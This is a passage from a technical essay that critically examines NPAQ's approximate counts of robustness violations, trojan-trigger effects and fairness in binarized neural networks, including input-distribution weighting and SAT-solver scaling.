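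The guarantee doesn't support the 11-of-16 result either. The largest ratio in the table is 961 to 518, or 1.86, well short of the 3.24 needed to settle a comparison, so none of the 16 comparisons is settled. Strictly, averages of 30 estimates at δ = 0.2 have no guarantee.

A defender of the claim could reply that ApproxMC's errors are usually much smaller than its guarantee allows. If every average were within 10 per cent of the truth, a ratio above 1.21 would settle a comparison. Nine of the 16 comparisons would then be settled, all in favour of the plain network. The five that favour the hardened networks have ratios between 1.07 and 1.21. The evidence for the claim would then look stronger than "11 of 16" suggests.

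It is less clear whether the assumption holds for BNNs. The assumption comes from comparisons with exact counts on other kinds of formula, and from three fairness formulas whose estimates barely changed when the tolerance was tightened. Zhang and colleagues made the direct comparison for robustness formulas by running both NPAQ and BDD4BNN on four networks, ten images and distances of two to four flips. NPAQ finished 115 of the 120 counts, and 89 of its estimates were within a factor of 1.8 of the exact count. Of the other 26, 19 were too high and seven were too low.

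Zhang and colleagues point out that 89 of 115 is 77 per cent, below the promised 80. That shortfall alone means little, because at a success rate of exactly 80 per cent we would expect 92 successes, give or take four. But bad luck with the random constraints can't explain the 19 overestimates. The inequality that bounds ApproxMC's errors also shows that, for any formula, the median of nine rounds has less than a one in a thousand chance of being more than 1.8 times too high.

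So either at least one of the programs had a fault, or they were counting different things. A different definition of a violation could explain the underestimates. When the network misreads the original image, nearly the whole region around that image counts as violations, but only if the standard is the correct digit. On the network with ARCH1's shape, NPAQ's average was 875 and the exact average was 1,806. Over ten images, the difference totals 9,310, a little less than two whole regions of 5,051 inputs each.

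I can find no equally simple explanation for the overestimates, and the exact figures are also open to doubt. For the network with ARCH3's shape, Zhang and colleagues report that 26 per cent of the images within three flips are violations, and 97 per cent of the images within four. NPAQ's estimate for four flips is 32 per cent. The 97 per cent is probably a mistake, since it would require nearly every image exactly four flips away to be a violation.

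The claim would be weak even if the counts were exact. A fair coin tossed 16 times lands heads 11 or more times about 10% of the time, and these 16 comparisons are less independent than coin tosses because each group of four shares one plain network. The result also depends heavily on the network's shape, since the plain network wins all four comparisons for ARCH1 but only one for ARCH4.

Besides changing robustness, retraining raised ARCH1's accuracy from 76 per cent to between 82 and 84, so the hardened networks had learned more about digits in general as well as seeing altered images. A fair test would retrain a plain network on unaltered images for the same number of epochs, and repeat each training run several times to show how much the counts vary by chance.

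An attacker needs only one violating image, so a defender would also want to know how many of the 30 regions contain none. The average doesn't show this, and the paper doesn't report it. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives only the total mentioned earlier, 125 of the 960 formulas, and doesn't separate plain networks from hardened ones.

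Running all 20 networks on every image within two flips of the 30 originals would settle the 16 comparisons without an estimate. This takes about three million runs, a small job for a computer, and anyone could do it because Baluta, Shen and colleagues offer the trained networks for download. A later section compares direct enumeration with counting.

### How far does a trojan reach?

Researchers usually measure a trojan attack by stamping the trigger on test images and recording how many receive the attacker's label. NPAQ can count over all 2^96 possible images that carry the trigger, more than any test set could cover.

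Baluta and colleagues adapted a trojan attack that Yingqi Liu and others had designed for ordinary networks. The original attack looks for units with large weights, which makes no sense when every weight is −1 or +1. The adapted version picks hidden units at random and uses gradient descent to find trigger pixels that increase those units' outputs. It then retrains the network on a mixture of clean images with their correct labels and images containing the trigger with the attacker's label.

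They did this for all four shapes and five target labels (0, 1, 4, 5 and 9), and saved each network after 1, 10 and 30 epochs. NPAQ counted 55 of the 60 snapshots and ran out of time on the other five, all of them ARCH4. Each cell below gives the share of all triggered images that received the target label, followed by the success rate on triggered test images.

| Network and target | Epoch 1 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 30 |
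|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH1, target 0 | 39.1% / 50.8% | 13.7% / 72.9% | 5.8% / 68.5% |
| ARCH1, target 9 | 2.3% / 53.7% | 12.1% / 61.9% | 0.19% / 77.7% |
| ARCH4, target 5 | 19.9% / 8.8% | 13.7% / 8.4% | 25.4% / 12.0% |

The two measures differ by far more than the tolerance. After 30 epochs, ARCH1 with target 9 gave the attacker's label to 78 per cent of the triggered test images but to only about 0.2 per cent of all possible triggered images. Even if the true share were 1.8 times as high, it would be only about 0.4 per cent. The test-set rate is higher in 51 of the 55 counted snapshots.

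A plausible explanation is that nearly all of the 2^96 images look like random noise. Retraining taught the network to respond to the trigger on images that look like digits, but did not cover noise.

An attacker might also use either measure to choose which snapshot to keep. Baluta and colleagues compared the choices for 20 combinations of shape and target, and the two measures led to the same snapshot in only ten. Unrelated choices among three snapshots would match in about seven. One of the ten matches, for ARCH4 with target 1, is uninformative because NPAQ finished only one of the three counts.

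In three of the ten disagreements, the snapshot with the highest count has more than 3.24 times the count of the snapshot that did best on the test set, which is enough to confirm the difference under the guarantee. In the other seven, the ratio is between 1.4 and 3.1. Those differences are probably real if NPAQ's errors are small, but they are not proven.

The paper interprets the counted share as the effectiveness of the attack on inputs outside the test set, but this would need a baseline. In any network with ten labels, the average share per label is 10 per cent, with or without a trojan, and in 32 of the 55 snapshots the target label received less than that. The counts for target 5 after one epoch are between 20 and 29 per cent for all four shapes, whereas those for target 9 are at most 7 per cent. This looks more like a bias in how these networks label noise than an effect of the trigger.

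The mismatch between the count and the attack's success is clearest for ARCH4 with target 5. Only 8 to 12 per cent of the triggered test images received the label 5, so the attack had hardly worked, yet the count is among the higher ones in the study. Baluta and colleagues report no counts for the networks before the attack, so we can't tell from their figures how much the trojan added.

Individual percentages are also too coarse to support fine comparisons. ARCH1 with target 1 has exactly 42.97 per cent at both epoch 1 and epoch 30, which isn't necessarily a copying error. ApproxMC's estimates are always a whole number up to 72, multiplied by a power of two (here 55 × 2^89 of the 2^96 images), so two quite different true counts can easily produce the same estimate.

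### Fairness on income records

Baluta and colleagues compared "Married" with "Divorced", "Female" with "Male" and "White" with "Black". For each network and feature they made the three counts described earlier: pairs with equal predictions, pairs where the change raises the prediction, and pairs where it lowers it. The results for race are:

| Network | Same prediction | Higher for "Black" | Lower for "Black" | Sum |
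|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH1 | 84.87% | 5.57% | 9.16% | 99.60% |
| ARCH2 | 79.82% | 14.34% | 8.63% | 102.79% |
| ARCH3 | 78.23% | 6.24% | 18.58% | 103.05% |
| ARCH4 | 82.21% | 5.84% | 10.35% | 98.40% |

The last column, which isn't in the paper, is a check on the estimates, because the true shares must sum to 100 per cent. NPAQ estimated each share separately, and its guarantee allows the sum to be anywhere from 56 to 180 per cent. Over all three features, the 12 sums range from 98.4 to 103.1 per cent and differ from 100 by about one percentage point on average.

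This is good evidence that NPAQ's errors were small on these formulas, and it is somewhat at odds with Zhang and colleagues' comparison on robustness formulas. But the sum mostly tests the count of pairs with equal predictions, which make up 72 to 89 per cent of the total. A 30 per cent error in ARCH1's 5.57 per cent would move the sum by less than two percentage points. The sum also can't detect a mistake that affects all three formulas alike, such as a wrong encoding of the network.

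Baluta and colleagues report that changing the sensitive feature alters the prediction for 19 per cent of pairs, averaged over the 12 cases. They add that most of their models have a "fairness score", the share of pairs with equal predictions, below 81 per cent. Their table shows this for only half of the models. ARCH2 and ARCH3 score below 81 per cent for every feature, while ARCH1 and ARCH4 always score above it.

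The separate counts should be most helpful for showing the direction of the bias, but here the paper's text doesn't match its table. On race, Baluta and colleagues write that changing "White" to "Black" tends to raise the prediction for ARCH2 and lower it for the "other" three models, which they list as ARCH1, ARCH2 and ARCH4. The table shows that the second ARCH2 should be ARCH3.

The text on marital status has a more serious problem. It states that for all four networks, changing "Married" to "Divorced" moves predictions from low to high. The table has the opposite:

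| Network | Same prediction | Higher for "Divorced" | Lower for "Divorced" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH1 | 89.22% | 0.00% | 10.78% |
| ARCH2 | 76.59% | 4.09% | 20.07% |
| ARCH3 | 72.50% | 4.37% | 21.93% |
| ARCH4 | 81.79% | 3.81% | 13.75% |

These column headings match how the paper's text reads the same columns for gender and race. They also agree with the paper's test of different tolerances, which counted low-to-high changes for ARCH2. After adjusting for the number of valid records in each query, the estimates in that test are in the same proportions as ARCH2's "higher" shares for the three features, to within about 1 per cent. So the text is probably wrong about marital status, and the table is probably right that these networks tend to predict a lower income for the divorced record.

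The guarantee is enough to determine whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction more often only when one of those two counts is more than 3.24 times the other, and then with the usual confidence of at least 0.6 for each pair of estimates. For marital status, the ratio exceeds 3.24 in all four networks. For gender, it does so only in ARCH1, where "Male" raises the prediction in 9.13 per cent of pairs and lowers it in 2.07 per cent. For race, it does so in none of the networks, and the closest is ARCH3, with a ratio of 2.98.

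If the errors are as small as the sums suggest, all 12 directions are real, which would make the differences between the networks more interesting. "Male" raises the prediction more often than it lowers it for ARCH1 and ARCH2, and the reverse is true for ARCH3 and ARCH4, although all four were trained on the same data. Baluta and colleagues trained one income network per shape, so their counts can't show whether the shape causes this or whether two networks of the same shape would differ just as much. Training each shape ten times and counting again would answer that, and it would be practical for the smaller networks, since each count for ARCH2 takes about 20 minutes.

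### Counts since NPAQ

Narodytska and colleagues applied ApproxMC3 to networks with four hidden layers and full-size images. Their training method sets most weights to zero, leaving 20,000 to 41,000 of about 623,000 nonzero. Some versions also encourage units to keep the same output for all inputs near the original. They allowed each pixel's brightness to change by at most five levels. The network first turns each pixel into a bit by comparing it with a threshold, so these changes can flip only pixels that are already close to their threshold. ApproxMC3 then counted the bit patterns that produce a wrong answer.

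On MNIST, the average share of violating patterns was 4 to 7 per cent across the four versions of the network. It was about the same on Fashion, a set of clothing images, and 16 to 17 per cent on MNISTBG, a harder variant of MNIST. ApproxMC3 finished 70 to 100 per cent of the counts within ten minutes each. Narodytska and colleagues conclude that zeroing weights and stabilising units doesn't significantly change the probability that a perturbed input is adversarial.

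The study's averages seem to cover only images that have at least one violation. On MNIST, a solver found a violation for 13 of 100 images with one version of the network, and for 43 of 100 with the version that also stabilised units. The average shares were 7 and 5 per cent respectively, which makes the stabilised network look slightly better. Counting the other images as zero lowers the averages to roughly 0.9 and 2 per cent, which makes the stabilised network look about twice as bad. The study has no counts for an ordinary BNN of the same size, because the encoding ran out of memory or the solver ran out of time.

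Zhang and colleagues also counted the violations exactly by the wrong label each receives. In the network with ARCH2's shape, most of the violations around a 1 or a 5 are classified as a 3. In the network with 784 inputs, which has 88 per cent accuracy, eight of the ten images have no violations within two flips. The other two are the 1, whose violations are all classified as a 2, and the 5, whose violations are all classified as a 3. The average of 9.3 per cent over the ten images therefore comes entirely from these two, whose shares must add up to about 93 per cent. At least one of them must have violations in almost half of its region or more, which would be natural if the network had misclassified the original image.

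Researchers have also used counting to check explanations of a BNN's answers, as in the 2019 tests of ANCHOR. An explanation is a small set of pixels that, when fixed, is meant to keep the network's answer the same for at least a fraction T of all settings of the other pixels. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) uses approximate counting to build such explanations for networks trained to separate two classes of binarized images. In preliminary tests, counting and random sampling gave similar results for T up to 0.97. We would expect them to agree at that threshold, because the exceptions make up 3 per cent of the settings, which a few thousand random samples can measure well.

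## Which input distribution does the count assume?

Dividing a count by the number of possible inputs gives a probability only if every input is equally likely. Baluta and colleagues write in their problem definition that NPAQ "implicitly assumes a uniform distribution". They leave counting with unequal weights to future work.

### What a uniformly random input looks like

A uniformly random 100-pixel image is noise. Each pixel is black with probability one half, so about 50 black pixels are scattered over the whole image. A 10 × 10 image has 180 pairs of neighbouring pixels, and in a random image about 90 of those pairs differ in colour. In a crude "1", drawn as a bar two pixels wide and eight tall, only 20 pairs differ. A percentage computed over all images that contain a trojan trigger therefore mostly measures how the network labels noise.

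The income records have a similar problem. Their 66 bits allow about 7 × 10^19 codes, or roughly nine billion for every person alive. Some codes describe nobody, such as the code for a teenager with a doctorate. The census data also records each person's place in the household, so changing only "Married" to "Divorced" can leave a divorced person listed as a "husband" or "wife". NPAQ also sorts numerical attributes such as age into groups, and each group's code has the same weight whether 1 or 40 per cent of people belong to it.

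The figures Baluta and colleagues report are percentages of input codes, not of individuals, though the paper's wording is sometimes misleading. They first describe their 19 per cent average for changed predictions, correctly, as a share of "all possible inputs". But they then restate the result in terms of two individuals, and the heading of their fairness table refers to a percentage of individuals.

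### Restricting the region

NPAQ already reduces the problem in two ways. One is to add clauses that exclude meaningless codes, such as the three unused codes for race. Without these clauses, three-eighths of the encoded inputs in a gender count would have a race that doesn't exist. The clauses remove impossible values of a single attribute, but not impossible combinations such as the divorced husband. An analyst could add clauses for those too, if someone listed them.

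The other is to count only near a real input. All 5,051 images within two flips of a real digit look much like that digit, so a percentage of this region is far more relevant to use than a percentage of all patterns. (Fixing a trigger restricts the region too, but the other 96 pixels are still noise.)

Equal weights can be misleading even in such a small region. Suppose the real source of error is a noisy scanner that flips each pixel independently with probability 1%. The table compares equal weights with weights based on the scanner's flip probability, ignoring scans with more than two flipped pixels.

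| Flipped pixels | Number of images | Weight in the count | Weight under scanner noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.02% | 40% |
| 1 | 100 | 2% | 40% |
| 2 | 4,950 | 98% | 20% |

Suppose that 561 of these images, or 11.1 per cent of the region, are violations. If all 561 have two flips, the scanner produces a violation in 2.3 per cent of these scans. If they include all 100 images with one flip, it produces a violation in 42 per cent, although the exact count is the same.

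This case is easy to handle because scanner noise is equally likely to produce any image with a given number of flips. An analyst can count each number of flips separately and weight each result by the probability of that many flips. NPAQ's counts for exactly three, four and five flips already have this form, so only the counts for one and two flips would need separating.

### Giving the input bits weights

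Weighted model counting is the general tool. In Zhang, Ge and Ma's definition, each variable has a weight w between 0 and 1 for being true and a weight 1 − w for being false. The weight of a solution is the product of the weights of its literals, and the weighted count is the sum over all solutions. If the input bits are independent and each weight is the probability that its bit is true, the weighted count is the probability of a violation. If every weight is one half, the weighted count is the ordinary count divided by 2^n.

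An ordinary counter can compute a weighted count if we build each biased bit from fair ones. Take the three-input toy network and suppose that x1 is 1 with probability 3/4. We add two fair bits, a and b, and require x1 to equal "a or b", which is true for three of their four settings. This takes three clauses:

- not x1 or a or b
- x1 or not a
- x1 or not b

The altered network f2 outputs 0 on a triggered input exactly when x1 is 0, which now requires a and b both to be 0. With x3 fixed at 1, two of the eight settings of a, b and x2 qualify, so a quarter of triggered inputs give the attacker's output, instead of the half found under equal weights. For the original network, x2 must also be 0, so the share falls from a quarter to an eighth.

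The projection set also has to change, from x1, x2 and x3 to a, b, x2 and x3. If the counter still projected onto x1, it would merge the three settings of a and b that make x1 true and return the uniform count again.

Meel describes the general method, which he published with Supratik Chakraborty, Dror Fried and Moshe Vardi in 2015. It handles any weight of the form k/2^m. First, k is written as m binary digits. Then m fair bits are joined into a chain, with "or" for a digit 1 and "and" for a digit 0. The last digit needs no connective. For 5/16, the digits are 0101 and the chain is "a1 and (a2 or (a3 and a4))". Working outwards, "a3 and a4" has probability 1/4, the "or" raises it to 5/8, and the final "and" halves that to 5/16.

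### What the weights cost

The weights barely enlarge the formula. Meel's experiments used weights with up to seven binary digits, which gives a precision of about two decimal places. Weighting all 66 bits of an income record this way adds at most 924 clauses to a formula that may have millions.

Hashing is affected more, because the projection set grows from 66 variables to 462, so the average XOR constraint has 231 variables instead of 33. ApproxMC also needs more constraints, since the formula has about 2^396 times as many solutions. The fairness count that took 55 constraints would take about 450 if the weighted share were similar.

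Meel found that ApproxMC2 "faced serious performance bottlenecks" on formulas reduced in this way, and suggests that the longer constraints are the likely cause. The reduction worked much better with exact counters. Of the 79 formulas that at least one method could count, the dedicated weighted counter SDD failed on 30, while the reduction combined with the exact counter sharpSAT failed on two. This advantage may not carry over to BNNs, because none of these formulas is described as a BNN, and the exact counter Ganak finished far fewer counts than ApproxMC on BNN robustness formulas.

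Weights such as 1/3 cause another problem because they cannot be written exactly as k/2^m. Dudek, Fried and Meel (2020), in *Taming Discrete Integration via the Boon of Dimensionality*, report that rounding produced errors of more than a factor of 10^8 even with simple weights. If each of 66 bits has weight 1/3, for instance, rounding it to 1/4 makes the weight of the input with every bit true too small by a factor of (4/3)^66, or about 180 million. Rounding to 43/128 instead reduces the error for that input to a factor of 1.67, which is still close to the factor of 1.8 allowed at ε = 0.8.

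The tool DeWeight avoids rounding by using one chain when the bit is true and another when it is false. For a weight of 1/3, it adds a single fair bit a and the condition "if x is true, a is true". This leaves three solutions, and x is true in one of them. In general, a weight of p/q needs enough new bits to count up to the larger of p and q − p. The original bit has to stay in the projection set because the new bits no longer determine it. A weight of 37/100 takes seven bits, six new ones and the original, so the XOR constraints are as long as with seven-digit rounding, but the weight is exact.

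Dudek and colleagues tested DeWeight with ApproxMC on formulas from neural network verification and say it is the first technique to give guaranteed estimates for them. They present it as lifting the restriction to equal weights in earlier work on such formulas. It comes closest to the extension Baluta and colleagues had in mind, but it still treats the input bits as independent.

Another approach puts the weights into the hashing algorithm itself. WeightMC, which Meel also describes, divides the solutions into cells of approximately equal total weight instead of equal size. It accepts any weight function that a program can evaluate on a given input, so in principle the weights could come from a learned model of digit images. But the user must supply a limit on the "tilt", the ratio of the largest solution weight to the smallest, and the running time grows roughly in proportion to that limit.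 If one solution has half of the total weight, a random constraint that splits the solutions into two cells puts it in only one of them, and neither cell gives a good estimate of the total.

Meel's tests mostly used a tilt of 5, but 66 free bits, each with probability 3/4, give a tilt of 3^66, about 3 × 10^31. He argues that large tilts are unlikely in practice because experts supply only rough probabilities. That may be true of the diagnostic models he had in mind, but it can't be true of images, where a digit is far more likely than noise.

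*A Model Counter's Guide to Probabilistic Systems* (2019) treats weighted variables as biased coins and concludes that converting the problem seems easier than adapting the counters, in line with the general preference for reduction.

### Why images are harder than biased coins

Independent weights can make each pixel black as often as it is in real digits, but the sampled images are random speckle, denser in the middle. Pixels in real digits depend on their neighbours because they belong to strokes.

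Meel shows how to attach weights to conditions rather than to single bits, which can express some of this dependence. For instance, we could give weight 1/4 to the condition "these two neighbouring pixels differ". The encoder adds two fair bits for each pair and requires both to be true whenever the pixels differ. The crude "1" then has 4^70 times the weight of a typical noise image. But this adds 360 variables to the projection set, and the weights no longer sum to 1, so the analyst has to estimate the total weight of all images separately and divide by it. If both estimates have a tolerance of 0.8, their ratio is guaranteed to within a factor of 3.24.

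This distribution is still a poor model of handwriting, because a blank image has no neighbouring pixels that differ and so has 4^20 times the weight of the "1". A realistic model would have to describe whole shapes.

In principle the encoder could use a generator, a second network that turns fair random bits into digit images. A tiny example of a generator is "a or b", which turns two fair bits into one that is 1 with probability 3/4. If the generator were also a BNN, the encoder could translate it exactly, feed its output to the network under test and count over the generator's input bits. The formula would then contain two networks, and the guarantee would cover only the images the generator produces, which might not match real ones.

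### Fairness for a real population

The choice of distribution matters most for fairness, because the result is supposed to be about people. Baluta and colleagues discuss an earlier tool that accounts for the distribution, FairSquare, published by Aws Albarghouthi and colleagues in 2017. It computes probability-weighted volumes over formulas about real numbers and can potentially handle any model written in its programming language, which should include a small BNN. Baluta and colleagues object that FairSquare converges to the right answer only in the limit and cannot guarantee a chosen accuracy in finite time. An analyst would therefore have to choose between a realistic population with FairSquare and an error guarantee with NPAQ. DeWeight offers the guarantee with weights, but only for populations whose bits are independent.

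Treating the bits as independent is a poor assumption even for race alone. Three independent bits have three adjustable probabilities, while the frequencies of five categories need four, so bit weights cannot match most real race distributions. Weighting the conditions "race is category 1", "race is category 2" and so on would solve this. Age, education and occupation also depend on one another, and capturing that would take many more conditions.

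The analyst must also choose whose distribution to use. Suppose that changing the gender alters the prediction exactly when a certain occupation bit is 1, and that this bit is 1 for 30 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women. The correct proportion of inputs whose prediction changes is then 50 per cent under the uniform distribution, 30 per cent under the distribution of men's records and 10 per cent under that of women's.

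### Is a uniform count worth having?

One argument for the uniform count is that it is reproducible. Anyone with the weights and the specification can estimate the same number, without a dataset or a population model that others might dispute. The count also includes inputs that no test set contains. If it is zero, the probability is zero under any distribution over the same inputs.

The objection is that counting all patterns in a large space equally gives almost no information about how a network behaves in use. Suppose that realistic digits make up one in 2^40 of all patterns. A network that failed on half of them and nowhere else would have a violation share of only 2^−41. Another network could have a share of 20 per cent with every violation on an unrealistic pattern. This is a problem for NPAQ's motivation, since designers who claim that a system behaves well "with high probability"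 presumably mean on the inputs it will receive.

The objection seems right for the trojan and fairness percentages, which shouldn't be read as rates among images or people. It is weaker for robustness, where every input in the region is a plausible distortion of a real image, though the percentage can still be far from the failure rate, as in the scanner example. Equal weights are a natural choice for questions about the function itself, such as how many inputs give a different output after an edit to the network.

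## How large a network can be counted, and what sets the limit?

The largest network in NPAQ's 2019 study had 400 hidden units and 51,410 parameters, which is tiny for an image classifier. Later counters are faster, but their published tests use either the same networks or networks that researchers trained to suit the solver. The number of solver calls per count barely depends on the network, so the time each call takes sets the limit.

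### Where NPAQ ran out of time

Baluta and colleagues gave each of their 1,056 formulas one processor core, 4 GB of memory and 24 hours. NPAQ finished 1,025 of them. It finished 93.2 per cent of all the formulas in the first 12 hours and only another 3.9 per cent in the next 12, so a two-day limit would probably not have added many.

Of the 31 failures, 26 were on robustness formulas and five were on trojan formulas. The hardened networks had no failures, but their formulas allowed at most two flips. ARCH4 produced a quarter of the formulas and 27 of the 31 failures.

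Baluta and colleagues attribute this to depth, since ARCH4 has three hidden layers. But ARCH4 also has more than three times as many parameters as ARCH3, so the results don't separate the effect of depth from that of size.

The share of inputs that satisfied the property did not significantly affect the running time. This is roughly what we would expect from the algorithm, because a cell has at most 72 solutions whatever the total. However, the finding covers only the formulas that NPAQ finished, and nearly all the shares in the published tables are above one in a thousand, so it is not evidence about very rare violations.

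### Parity constraints and clause learning

A SAT solver guesses a value for one variable and works out which other values follow, a step called propagation. If two of these values conflict, it traces the conflict back to the guesses that caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination. This method, conflict-driven clause learning, works well when a few guesses settle many other variables.

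A solver can't deduce anything from an XOR constraint until it has values for all but one of the constraint's variables. Zhao, Chaturapruek and colleagues (2015), in *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting*, give this as one reason long constraints are hard. For a 100-pixel image, an average constraint covers 50 pixels, so the solver needs values for 49 of them before it can deduce the last. Writing the constraint directly as clauses would take 2^49 of them, one to rule out each combination of values with the wrong parity. An encoder can use auxiliary variables to split the constraint into shorter ones, but the solver still has to combine them.

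Clauses are also poorly suited to combining parity constraints. Suppose that exactly one of x1 and x2 is true, exactly one of x2 and x3, and exactly one of x1 and x3. Adding the three conditions counts each variable twice, which gives an even total, but the sum of three odd numbers is odd, so the conditions contradict each other. This argument requires no guessing, whereas a clause-learning solver has to guess x1 and follow the consequences. That is easy with three variables, but resolution, the proof system underlying SAT solvers, needs exponentially long proofs for some larger sets of parity constraints.

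CryptoMiniSat, the solver inside ApproxMC, therefore uses Gauss-Jordan elimination, which adds constraints to one another to remove variables, as in solving linear equations by hand. The 2025 version described by Yang and colleagues runs all other propagation first and applies elimination only if that finds no conflict.

Elimination is fast, but it handles only the parity constraints. The solver still has to satisfy the rest of the formula, and the difficulty seems to depend on how many candidate inputs the parity constraints leave. One of NPAQ's trojan estimates for ARCH1 was 55 × 2^89 images, so a typical cell came from 89 constraints on 96 free pixels. Elimination left seven pixels free, so the solver had little more to do than run the network on 128 candidate images, 55 of which were solutions.

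A robustness formula with exactly five flips needs only about 20 parity constraints, which leave 2^80 candidate images. About 72 of these are five flips from the original, and the solver has to find the ones with a wrong label. The distance limit is a cardinality constraint, so Gaussian elimination can't use it. Finding a string with few ones that satisfies given parity conditions is a well-known hard problem in coding theory. This may partly explain why NPAQ failed on 17 of ARCH4's 30 five-flip formulas but on only five of its 15 trojan formulas. It can't be the whole explanation, because ARCH1's five-flip formulas have the same parity constraints and distance limit, and NPAQ finished all 30 of them.

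The number of candidates would also matter when violations are rare. If only one in 2^40 triggered images were a solution, a cell with 50 solutions would contain more than 2^45 candidates, and the solver would depend on learned clauses to rule out many of them at once.

The hardest solver calls in a round are usually those near the final number of constraints. With too few constraints, the solver finds 73 solutions and stops without proving anything. With far too many, hardly any candidates remain to exclude. In between, it has to find every solution in the cell and prove there are no others, with many candidates still to exclude. No search strategy can skip this proof, which probably explains why Meel's faster search saved far more solver calls than time on the karatsuba benchmark.

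### Why wide units settle late

The network also makes propagation difficult. Narodytska and colleagues (2020) point out that a unit's condition is an equivalence, meaning the output is true exactly when at least k inputs are true. Suppose a unit's output is true when not x1 + not x2 + x3 ≥ 2, and the solver has set x1 to 1. If the output has to be true, then x2 must be 0 and x3 must be 1. But if the solver doesn't yet know the output, which is usual in the middle of a network, it can't infer x2, x3 or the output.

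Wide units are harder for the solver. A unit with 100 inputs and k = 50 has a known output only once 50 inputs are true or 51 are false. If the inputs are independent and equally likely to be true or false, the solver needs to know more than 90 of them on average. It therefore has to know nearly all the outputs of one layer before it can deduce much about the next, and a conflict with the required label appears only at the network's output.

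This also explains why allowing more flips makes robustness formulas harder. Flipping one pixel changes the number of true literals in a first-layer unit by one. If the original image leaves the unit at least five above its threshold, no image within five flips can turn it off. Such a unit is stable, and the solver can treat its output as a constant.

If the weights were random and k were 50, about 31 per cent of first-layer units would be unstable within two flips, and 68 per cent within five. Trained weights aren't random, so these figures are only illustrative, but the share of unstable units must rise with the number of flips in any network.

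Narodytska and colleagues suggest that a solver would find conflicts sooner if it worked through the layers in order, forward or backward, instead of jumping between them. At the time, they knew of no solver that combined this ordering with splitting the formula into its layers.

### Shorter parity constraints

If long XOR constraints are the problem, the counter can shorten them by including each variable with a probability, or density, well below one half. The average cell size doesn't change, because each solution still satisfies each constraint with probability one half. But the counter loses control over how much cell sizes vary around that average.

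A formula over 100 pixels that fixes 76 of them and accepts every setting of the other 24 has 2^24 solutions. Twenty constraints should leave an average of 16 in each cell. With ordinary constraints, at least 94 per cent of cells contain a solution. If each constraint instead includes each pixel with a probability of 5 per cent, it has a 29 per cent chance of missing all 24 free pixels, in which case it keeps either all the solutions or none. More than 95 per cent of cells are then empty, and the rest contain more than 370 solutions on average. A counter that repeated this nine times would usually find empty cells, so its median would be far too low.

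Zhao and colleagues used a set of this kind to prove how short the constraints can be in a simpler test, which only checks whether any solution survives. If the number of constraints m grows in proportion to the number of variables, the density must be at least about (log m)/m, and a small multiple of that is enough. The length of the constraints then grows only logarithmically with the number of variables.

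They also showed that a lower bound on the count holds however short the constraints are. For example, if a user draws 20 constraints at a time, repeats this 100 times, and finds that a solution survives at least half the time, the formula has at least 2^18 solutions with more than 99.9 per cent confidence. An upper bound is harder, because no solution surviving can mean either that there are few solutions or that the constraints have failed to separate them. Zhao and colleagues derived the first useful upper bound for short constraints, but it becomes looser as the constraints get shorter. Simply shortening the constraints therefore gives the user a range whose width they can't choose, instead of an estimate with a chosen tolerance.

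Meel and Akshay (2020), in *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting*, kept the tolerance. They showed that the variation is greatest when the solutions are packed closely together, and used this to find how sparse each constraint can safely be. Their first eleven constraints have the usual density of one half. From the twelfth on, the density of the i-th constraint is close to 1.6 log₂(i + 1)/i, which falls as i grows. Their counter, ApproxMC5, has the same form of guarantee as ApproxMC.

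Robustness formulas benefit little from this because they need few constraints. The twentieth constraint has 35 pixels on average instead of 50. The reduction is larger for the fairness count that took 55 constraints, where the last would have 11 variables instead of 33.

ApproxMC5 also has to list more solutions. With ε = 0.8, its cells can have up to 80 solutions, and it starts hashing only if the formula has more than 1,282. ApproxMC5 counted the roughly 2^1761 solutions of one circuit formula in 72 seconds, while ApproxMC4 timed out at 5,000 seconds. On another formula, with about 2^56 solutions, ApproxMC4 finished in 4,275 seconds and ApproxMC5 timed out. In the selected results that Meel and Akshay print, ApproxMC5 is faster on most formulas with 2^246 or more solutions and slower, or unable to finish, on every formula with fewer than 2^83.

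NPAQ's robustness and fairness counts are in the slower range, and its trojan counts, at up to 2^96, are only just above it. A trojan formula for a full-size image of 784 pixels could have close to 2^780 solutions, and sparse constraints might help there.

Using a lower density than the proof allows would be risky, especially for robustness, because short constraints work worst when the violating images are close to one another. Two images that are each five flips from the same original differ in at most ten pixels, and some pairs differ in only two. At a density of 10 per cent, a constraint gives a pair that differs in two pixels the same parity 82 per cent of the time. After 20 constraints, the two images would be in the same cell about 20,000 times as often as under ordinary constraints.

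### Keeping each unit whole

Yang and colleagues left the parity constraints at full length and changed how the solver represents the network. Their solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, stores each unit as a single constraint that the output is true exactly when at least k of a given set of literals are true. For each constraint, it keeps one count of the literals that are true so far and another of those without a value.

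One example is a unit with output x4 that fires when x1 + not x2 + x3 ≥ 2. At the start, all three literals are unassigned, so none is true yet. The solver uses four rules, stated in terms of the number of true literals T, the number of unassigned literals U, and the threshold k, which is 2 here.

| Rule | Known values | T | U | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If T ≥ k, the output is true | x1 = 1, x2 = 0 | 2 | 1 | x4 = 1 |
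| If T + U < k, the output is false | x1 = 0, x2 = 1 | 0 | 1 | x4 = 0 |
| If the output is true and T + U = k, all remaining literals are true | x4 = 1, x1 = 0 | 0 | 2 | x2 = 0, x3 = 1 |
| If the output is false and T = k − 1, all remaining literals are false | x4 = 0, x3 = 1 | 1 | 2 | x1 = 0, x2 = 1 |

The first two rules work forwards from the unit's inputs, and the last two work backwards from its output. The same counters also show when the current values conflict, which happens if the output is true but T + U is less than k, or if the output is false but T has reached k.

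A small formula from Yang and colleagues combines the unit above with the clauses (x1 or not x2), (not x1 or x3) and (not x4), and with the parity constraint that an odd number of x1, x2 and x3 are true.

1. The clause (not x4) sets x4 to 0.
2. The solver guesses x3 = 1. The fourth rule gives x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, which violates (x1 or not x2).
3. The solver learns that x3 must be 0. Then (not x1 or x3) gives x1 = 0, and (x1 or not x2) gives x2 = 0.
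4. None of the three variables is true, so the parity condition fails. No guesses remain to undo, so the formula has no solution.

To learn from a conflict, the solver has to express each contributing unit's part in it as a clause. MiniSatCS, an earlier solver by Jia and Rinard, also keeps units whole, but its clauses are longer than necessary. If a unit with k = 50 has a false output and 70 true literals, MiniSatCS puts all 70 in the clause. CryptoMiniSat-BNN includes only 50, which is enough to show the conflict, and the shorter clause rules out more assignments.

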